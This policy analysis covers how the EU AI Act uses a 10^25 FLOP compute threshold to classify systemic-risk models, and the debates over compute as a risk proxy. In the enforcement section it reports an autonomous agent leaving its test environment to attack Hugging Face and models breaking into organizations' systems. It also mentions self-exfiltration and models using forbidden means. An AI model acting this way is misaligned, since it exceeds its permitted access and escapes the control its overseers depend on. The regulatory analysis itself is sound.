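Suppose the Commission accepts the arguments and Alder leaves the second tier. It could still come back. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, including one that never reached 10^25. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists what it has to consider:

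- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute, or an indication of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text to image
- benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including how many tasks it handles without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
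- the number of registered end users

Most of these are proxies as well. The first three describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how popular it is. The fifth is different because it considers whether a model can do many tasks, learn new ones and act without human control, which is close to what people mean by AGI. The Commission states in its online answers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. The annex doesn't mention skill at building weapons or attacking computers.

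Suppose that a year after its release, Alder is still unremarkable as a chatbot, but its developer has connected it to software tools, and 12,000 European businesses now use it to carry out long tasks without supervision. Its training compute has barely changed. The Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk, and the extra duties would start when the developer received the decision. After six months the developer could ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that had arisen since the decision.

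Designation can cover risky models that the threshold misses, but only if someone notices them. Providers of models below the threshold don't have to submit anything about systemic risk, so the Commission depends on its own staff, the scientific panel and public information. Designation also can't cover a toxin-only model, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

### Where 10^25 came from

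Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states settled the Act's main terms in December 2023. The Commission later explained the 10^25 threshold only briefly, saying that training with this much compute indicates that a model could significantly affect the European market, through its reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This explanation mostly repeats the definition of systemic risk, and it would justify 5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 equally well. By contrast, the Commission supported its own 10^23 indicator with estimates for actual models.

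A more practical explanation for the 10^25 threshold may be that it separated the leading model of the time from a strong but less advanced competitor, which is roughly what the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities would call for. Later estimates in *Data-Centric AI Governance* put GPT-4's training compute at a little over twice the threshold and Qwen-72B's at about an eighth of it. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so anyone who placed it above the threshold in 2023 was relying on an outside estimate.

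The European law therefore covered GPT-4, which the American order had exempted. Covering existing models suits a law about products on a market, while an order about national security could reasonably apply only to future ones.

### A moving definition and a fixed number

In 2023 the 10^25 threshold and the definition of high-impact capabilities covered roughly the same models, but only the definition adjusts without a change in the law. According to the guidelines, high-impact capabilities don't refer to a fixed level, and the Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve. The threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives 10^25 in the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, after that month's amendments to the Act.

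Suppose that the best model on the market took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Alder, at 1.4 × 10^25, used about a thirty-sixth as much. With similar training methods it would be far behind, but the law would still presume that it was one of the most advanced models. As the leading developers use more compute, more models like Alder will be above the threshold. Each provider can object, but the procedure was designed for exceptional cases. If dozens of ordinary models needed an exemption, the Commission would have to examine them one at a time, and the threshold would lose the administrative simplicity that justified it.

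A model trained with less compute than the threshold can also meet the definition of high-impact capabilities. For example, a company with better algorithms might match the leading models using only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the Commission wouldn't expect a notification from the company.

Raising the threshold would help with the first problem and make the second worse. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes 10^25 FLOP affordable for companies nowhere near the frontier.

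Another weakness of the relative definition is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2029, but if a dozen better models were available by then, it would no longer have high-impact capabilities under Article 3(64). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the most advanced models may bring novel risks because they are pushing the state of the art. This reason for focusing on the leading models makes sense for dangers nobody has discovered yet, but it is a weak reason to exempt an older model whose dangers are well known.

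An outdated threshold partly compensates for this. As long as the number stays at 10^25, the presumption covers any newly notified model above it, even one far from the frontier, and the provider has to object to avoid the classification. The fixed number therefore sets a minimum standard, which the definition lacks. But a provider that proved its model was well behind the leading ones could still avoid the classification, even if the model was dangerous, unless the Commission judged the model's impact serious enough to designate it.

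### Recital 110 and the duties in Article 55

Recital 110 gives the clearest account of what the legislators feared. The Commission's 2024 questions and answers summarize it with three examples: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, unintended loss of control over autonomous general-purpose models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which, along with loss of control, are the fears people most often associate with AGI.

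Their inclusion is good evidence that the drafters had more in mind than human misuse. It doesn't prove that the category stands in for AGI, because the same recital covers disinformation and discrimination, which much weaker systems can cause. A recital also creates no duties of its own, though it can help a court interpret the articles, which providers must comply with.

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties, all written in general terms. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They must secure the model and the equipment it runs on.

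Loss of control falls mainly under the first two duties. A provider would test, for example, whether Alder pursues a task by means its instructions forbid, and then reduce the risk. The other two duties come closest to covering self-replication. The Commission considers that the reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including what it calls "(self-)exfiltration", where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. There is no separate duty for models that train other models, which come under the general requirement to assess and reduce risk.

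The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, gives the details, and providers can choose to follow it to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter covers autonomous capabilities and the use of models as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Providers that don't sign may comply in their own way, but they must explain why their measures are adequate and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

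Heim and Koessler wanted test results to determine the heavier duties, but the EU AI Act applies the full set once it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. How much those duties require still depends on what testing finds, because a provider that finds little risk has little to reduce. If the Act covered a model like Alder unnecessarily, the provider's burden would be mostly evaluations, security and paperwork.

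### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

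Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Some later releases may also get this extra time, because the Commission treats every version a provider derives from the same main training run as one model. A 2026 release with a new name could legally count as a model from early 2025.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities, and can issue alerts that may lead to a designation. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the lead scientific adviser. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade secret protection. Without the list, outsiders can't tell which models the Commission has classified, because it keeps the information it gathers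 from providers confidential.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, though sources differ on the day. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to August 29. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), so August 29 may be the date of her announcement.

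The requests went to two groups. Virkkunen said in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but Virkkunen's figures fit better with the Commission's overall total of just over 30. Her description of the first group suggests the Commission is using its safety powers mainly on the leading developers. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that she had confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

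The Commission's requests for information followed incidents that involved loss of control over AI systems more than misuse. In July, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organizations' computer systems during tests. The requests are an early step that can lead to a formal investigation, and they don't classify any model. The Commission is using the Act to address loss of control, which the American definition mentioned only as its third example.

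The Commission plans to test the most advanced models itself as well as use what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments for these tests. Virkkunen said that such models were becoming harder to evaluate, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on external testing along with its questions. Such tests could eventually give the Commission the benchmarks it needs to judge high-impact capabilities directly instead of presuming them from compute, as it does now.

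## The arguments for and against training compute as a proxy

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The main evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) presents one of the best known, which is based on how well more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, predicted text.

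### How loss falls as compute grows

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that does come next. Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss at the end of the main training run with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.
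- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink.

The best fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so total compute is roughly 6 × N × D. More compute can shrink the last two terms, which make up the reducible loss, but it can't change E.

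The American threshold of 10^26 is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. If a developer scales up from the European threshold to the American one and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.16 times. The parameter term then shrinks by 32 percent (a factor of 3.16^0.34, or 1.48), and the data term by 28 percent (a factor of 3.16^0.28, or 1.38).

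For a model with 20 tokens per parameter, the reducible loss falls from about 0.161 to 0.114, or 29 percent. The total loss falls only from about 1.85 to 1.80, because most of it is the irreducible term, E. Both figures are extrapolations, since these models would be far larger than any Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula.

The calculation doesn't show which tasks the model gets better at. Loss is an average over all the test text, and very little of that text concerns anything dangerous. If one token in 100,000 came from a passage about growing pathogens, and the loss on those tokens fell from 2 to 1, the average would drop by 0.00001. A drop of 0.05 could come entirely from better grammar and recall of harmless facts, or it could include a new ability to find flaws in software.

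### Corrections since 2022

The formula, now partly of historical interest, replaced earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues (2020) to use most of any extra compute on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger but trained it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The two models would therefore fall on the same side of any compute threshold, yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and beat Gopher by more than 7 points on a broad test of knowledge.

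Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, then found that the published numbers didn't fit the data. They recovered about 240 of the original results from the position and color of dots on a graph, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which distorted its predictions. The new fit put α at 0.348 and β at 0.366, so ten times more compute cuts the two terms by 33 and 34 percent, and the result of the worked example hardly changes. However, the new estimate of E is higher, at 1.82, which leaves a reducible loss of only about 0.095 at 10^25 operations.

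An even split between parameters and data is close to ideal because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if they were further apart, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would drift with scale. A ratio of about 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run. These developers accept a higher loss than they could have achieved with the same training compute.

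A more serious problem for lawmakers is that the formula predicts large models poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original experiments well, but that its errors grow as it is extrapolated to models trained with more compute than those used to fit it. Setting a threshold above the frontier depends on this kind of extrapolation.

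### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they argue it is the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They say it tracks capability, is easy to calculate, is known before training ends, and has some other practical advantages.

One argument for using training compute as a proxy is that it is hard to game. A developer who wanted to escape regulation could make a model score badly on a benchmark without making it much weaker. But cutting the training compute, with the same methods, makes the model weaker and so less of a concern. Compute is also hard to hide, because a cloud company can check how much a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

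Another argument for using training compute is that it is expensive, so a threshold of 10^25 operations or more spares universities and most small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. This protection weakens as hardware improves. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and at that rate a run of 10^26 operations would cost $7 million after about seven years.

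Heim and Koessler want the threshold to give regulators a view of the most advanced models and to make companies invest in understanding them. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, could apply from the start, but a company should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Similarly, when the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks, it first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies the site thoroughly only if it does.

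Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, adds a reason to watch the largest training runs. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first.

### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language model company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents a shorter version of her case to policymakers.

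Her main objection is that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Developers can improve a model without much extra training compute by using cleaner data, training it to follow instructions, or using distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A new architecture can change the relationship altogether, as the transformer did for language models.

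Hooker supports this with results from a public leaderboard. Over two years, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent, and some of these models beat others more than ten times their size. This evidence is weaker than it looks because parameter count doesn't measure compute. Chinchilla, for example, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used the same compute. The leaderboard results count mainly against the American definition, which requires tens of billions of parameters, and much less against the 10^26 threshold. Chinchilla and Gopher are better evidence for her argument, since their capabilities differed clearly despite equal compute.

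She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and notes that many published scaling laws rest on fewer than a hundred models. But she reports that the ability to write code, which matters for cyberattacks, has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

She also complains that a compute count treats two models as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. That is true, but it is a weak objection to these laws, because the American order and the European Commission both disregard safeguards on purpose.

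Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one, so that regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. She argues that fixed thresholds work well for things whose distribution hardly changes, such as birth weight. For things that do change, governments often use relative measures. The EU, for instance, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of the median.

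Regulating a fixed share of models, ranked by training compute, would keep the number of covered models manageable and stop the threshold from going out of date. But it would lose most of what makes compute attractive to lawmakers. A developer can't know before training where its model will rank, because that depends on what everyone else releases that year. Officials would need information on every model to rank them. The scheme would also cover the same share of models whether all of them were dangerous or none were.

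Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Their objection is reasonable for the main American trigger, which led only to a report. It is weaker for the order's rules on foreign cloud customers, which judged capability by compute alone, and for the European presumption, which brings a full set of duties. They defend the European law by arguing that its code of practice can adjust those duties to what testing finds.

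### The precedent of computer export controls

The United States has used a computing threshold before, in export controls on powerful computers that were based on speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, government experts and industry representatives agreed that this was an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers needed an export license. It did not account for new processor designs or for buyers linking several slower machines together. A Commerce Department committee considered three alternatives, but none solved the problem of linked machines. The Congressional Research Service (2003) described continuing complaints about MTOPS and no consensus on a replacement.

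Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes how the export controls once covered an Apple desktop computer and how Apple used the classification in its marketing. The Clinton administration raised the threshold in January 2000. A recent Mac is about 4,000 times as fast as a machine that performs a billion operations per second, and Apple can export it freely.

The comparison with AI thresholds is only partly fair. Linking machines doesn't defeat a threshold on total operations, because the total includes the work of all of them. But a fixed total goes out of date much as a fixed speed does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favors using compute to govern AI, acknowledges that progress in hardware and software will weaken many such measures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) accepts the case for using compute as a first filter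 but warns that any fixed threshold will cover more and more models.

MTOPS also shows that a government may keep using a measure its own experts consider invalid, because nobody can agree on a better one.

### What survives of the filter

A filter can cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones, and testing corrects only the first mistake. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and a threshold covers 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones. Tests can clear the 16 harmless models at a modest cost, but nobody tests the fifth dangerous model, because it never reached the threshold. Describing compute as a mere filter therefore answers the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, but not Hooker's concern that they miss dangerous ones.

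Heim and Koessler suggest in response that a regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower than it otherwise would, to allow for future improvements in post-training. They also think these improvements are unlikely to let a model skip several generations, because some of the techniques work better on larger models. On this view, post-training makes all models more capable but doesn't change their ranking much.

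Inference compute is a harder problem because a model below the threshold might match one above it by spending more computation on each answer, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. But a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. Counting inference toward the threshold would create a new difficulty, because the total would depend on how people use the model after its release. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also finds the American and European triggers vulnerable because both assume that progress comes mainly from larger training runs. Fine-tuning adds to the problem, since it typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

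The arguments support using a compute threshold for early warning of new dangers, but not the broader claim that more compute means more risk. If new dangers tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, officials can use a threshold near the frontier to decide which models to check. Once a danger is known, models trained with less compute will acquire it too, at a speed that depends on algorithmic efficiency, so the same threshold can't keep identifying every model that has it.

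### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Because training compute is a limited proxy, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung use it for only one of three kinds of threshold. The other two are capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, and risk thresholds, which are limits on the severity and likelihood of harm that society will accept.

| Threshold | What it should do | Main weakness |
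|---|---|---|
| Compute | Select models for testing and oversight | Tracks risk poorly |
| Capability | Trigger additional safety measures | Requires tests of the model |
| Risk | Help decide where to set capability thresholds | Depends on unreliable estimates |

Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace how a model could lead to harm and work out how capable it would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in roughly this way to decide which safety measures are adequate.

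Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a successful biological attack each year. Suppose also that 50 people a year make a serious attempt, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. A model that raised each person's chance to three in a million would add 50 × 2 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold would then be a threefold increase in a novice's chance of success, which testers could try to estimate in an experiment.

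If the true number of attempts were 500, the acceptable increase would be only 20 percent. Nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of ten, so Koessler and colleagues advise against basing a decision on such estimates alone. They also warn that a company might understate its estimates to stay under a limit. Neither law includes a comparable calculation for 10^25 or 10^26.

### Does danger belong to the model or to its use?

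The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an assumption behind all three thresholds, that a model itself can be dangerous. They argue that safety isn't a property of a model, because harm depends on who uses it and for what. A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. On this view, the law should regulate hospitals, banks, employers and criminals rather than training runs.

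Hooker also argues that companies rarely deploy a model by itself. They connect it to other models, databases and tools, and the risk comes from the combination. Several models that are harmless individually could form a dangerous system, which a threshold for single models would miss.

The usual reply is that a broad model has no single use to regulate, as European legislators found when ChatGPT appeared. A developer that sells access to millions of people can't list what they will do with it, and a rule for hospitals doesn't cover a user who wants to build a weapon. That user won't follow rules on proper use anyway, so it may be easier to regulate the few companies that create the capability.

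The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Heim and Koessler agree that many harms depend on context, and they would leave discrimination in hiring or education largely to rules on those uses, without a compute threshold. They defend thresholds only for large-scale harms from the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for disinformation and discrimination, which the European law also counts among systemic risks. For these harms, who uses a model and how they use it matter far more than how much compute went into it.

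### Breadth, performance and autonomy

The case for compute is strongest for breadth, one of the three parts of dangerous generality. A model can't reach a low loss on text about every subject without some competence in many of them, so when the training data are broad, more compute usually goes with a wider range of abilities. But compute doesn't measure how broad the data were, which is why the European law also has a criterion for generality. Hooker's warning about small models also applies to breadth, because a model can be quite versatile well below 10^25 FLOP.

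Breadth can also raise the compute a model needs. Hooker notes that a multilingual model takes more compute than a single-language model to do equally well in each language, because the languages share its limited capacity. She regards this as unfair to developers who serve many languages. A law aimed at generality might reasonably cover such a model sooner, although fluency in many languages is not the kind of breadth that worries regulators. The argument for regulating uses instead of models is weakest for models with broad abilities, because the more things a model can do, the harder it is to write rules for each of them.

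How well training compute predicts performance at harmful tasks depends on the task. Progress in writing code is predictable, which makes compute a more plausible guide to hacking than to biology. Heim and Koessler report that research on scaling laws for biological models is scarce, and that specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to cover those tools would cover many developers.

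One of Hooker's own findings may support using training compute as a proxy. She reports that very large increases in model size bring the biggest gains on rare features of the training data, which she presents as a sign of inefficiency. Detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon is presumably rare in that data. If so, scale may add most in the areas that worry regulators, at least until a developer distills the knowledge into a smaller model. The objection from use is strong when applied to performance, since the skills that make an attack possible are often the ones that defenders need.

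Training compute is least useful as a proxy for autonomy. Much of a model's ability to act alone comes from what developers add after training, such as access to software tools, a longer working memory or other models to cooperate with. Hooker observes that models with tools outperform the same kind of model without them. These additions add little or nothing to the training compute total. The filter argument still partly applies, because techniques that work better on larger models could make those models the most likely to become capable agents. A threshold could then identify which models to test for autonomy, but the tests would have to include the tools.

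The objection that risk depends on how a model is used also applies differently when a model acts without instructions. Deployment still matters, because an operator chooses what access to give the model. But if the model pursues a task by means its operator has forbidden, a rule about what people may do with it comes too late, and officials need to know what it can do before anyone connects it to other systems.

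## How training compute is counted

Developers have to estimate a model's training compute, either from the model's design or from the chips used to train it. The European Commission accepts both methods in its July 2025 guidelines, and an annex sets out which operations count toward the total.

### Counting from the model's design

For most language models, the rule of thumb from scaling-law research is enough:

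training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to adjust every parameter, which takes about four operations per parameter. A token counts each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples had 61 billion tokens of data but went through them 164 times, so the formula uses about 10 trillion tokens.

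Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the European threshold and less than half of the American one. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes out below both, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

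DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, a network made of many sub-networks that sends each token through only a few of them. Parameters in the idle sub-networks aren't counted because they do no arithmetic for that token. Using all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

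The Commission offers the short formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Its general formula multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives the same result as using the number of active parameters in the short formula.

The short formula also ignores work that grows with the length of text a model processes at once. The Commission considers this work negligible if the model's parameters far outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in that text. For 128,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,700, so any language model meets the condition. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper the Commission cites for the formula, instead compared the length of the text with the width of the network, which is far smaller than its parameter count. The Commission seems to have copied the condition wrongly, and a developer that relied on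 it while training on very long documents could undercount its compute.

### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed. For example, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 70 days at 40 percent utilization. Such a run could have produced Llama 3.1 405B.

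Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers to know, partly because chips can spend time on operations that don't count toward the total. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them later. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission excludes the repeated operations, so a developer that forgot to deduct them could overstate its total by a third.

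One of the Commission's examples shows how much the two methods can differ. For a language model with a billion parameters, the Commission started from 370,000 hours of H100 time, assumed 50 percent utilization and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations. Under the formula based on parameters and tokens, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach this total, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Either the chips were much less busy than the Commission assumed, or some of the hours went to other work. An outsider without the developer's records would have to guess which.

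### What counts as training

The 10^25 threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including anything that directly updates its parameters. It also applies the rule to particular cases and says the list of exclusions may change.

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
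| Main training run and the provider's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training the weights that a developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
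| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |

The 10^23 indicator uses a narrower total, limited to computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. A model can therefore have one total for deciding whether it is general-purpose and a larger one for deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

The annex excludes computation that helps only through lessons people learn from it. That exclusion would normally cover an abandoned training run, though the annex doesn't mention failed runs by name. If a run crashes and the developer resumes from a saved copy, the computation up to that copy is still reflected in the model and should count, but the computation lost after it arguably shouldn't.

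Synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model generates, can add a lot to the total. Suppose the Alder model from the European example has 150 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Its developer has a copy of Alder write practice answers, keeps one in ten and trains Alder on those. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 3 × 10^11 operations, and training on it takes three times as many. Each kept token therefore adds 3.9 × 10^12 operations, most of them used to generate the discarded answers. Alder would cross 10^25 after training on about 260 billion of these tokens, or about 830 billion if discarded answers didn't count.

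If the developer published all the synthetic data it generated, the compute used to generate it would no longer count, and Alder could train on 1.1 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. That makes sense for text a developer finds on the web, but the wording also seems to cover text a developer generates and publishes itself.

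Reinforcement learning works much like the Alder example. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the compute used for parameter updates counts as training compute, and so does the compute used to generate the attempts if they are private synthetic data.

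Computation used to answer users doesn't count toward training compute, even though extra reasoning time can make a model more capable. It is less clear whether that computation counts if a company later trains on its chatbot's answers to customers. Read literally, the rule on private synthetic data would include the computation that produced those answers.

The Commission's approach resembles one that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre that Heim also co-wrote. They would count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates and allow exclusions only on clear criteria. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, because training methods change so quickly.

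### Modifying someone else's model

When a company keeps training its own model, the additional compute counts toward that model's total. The Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as the indicator of such a change.

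A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that retrained every parameter would reach that after about 5.2 trillion tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because the same change takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated companies that modify small models more leniently.

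If the modifier doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If DeepSeek had kept its figures secret, a company modifying V3 might have faced a limit about 33 times lower.

Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute, because fine-tuning takes so little. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to spare most companies that adapt a model. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the law presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company takes on the heavier duties.

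The one-third rule can miss small amounts of training that make a model much more dangerous. Stripping the safeguards from an open model, for example, takes little computation. The rule is only an indicator, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk. But a company that checked only the amount of compute would conclude that it had no new duties.

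The American texts treat later training differently. Executive Order 14110 covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and did not say whether fine-tuning counted. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning several months later. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, and since both stages are training, the natural reading is that the model was reportable. But the rule Commerce proposed in 2024 referred to a "training run", and neither run passes the threshold alone.

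California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, removes this doubt. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so the developer in the example would exceed the threshold. A small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model apparently would not become a "frontier developer", because that definition is based on the computing power the firm itself has used or intends to use. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

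An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which never became law, set a separate threshold for modifications. According to the California State Assembly's summary, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. That is 30 percent of the training compute of an original model at exactly 10^26 operations, close to the European threshold of one third, but only 3 percent for a model at 10^27.

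### Does a student inherit its teacher's compute?

Suppose a developer uses distillation to train a small "student" model from a large "teacher" that took 10^26 operations to train. The student has 70 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations. If the teacher generated a trillion of those tokens using 500 billion active parameters, and the developer kept those tokens private, generating them adds 10^24 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the European threshold. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be about 1.05 × 10^26, above both the European and American thresholds.

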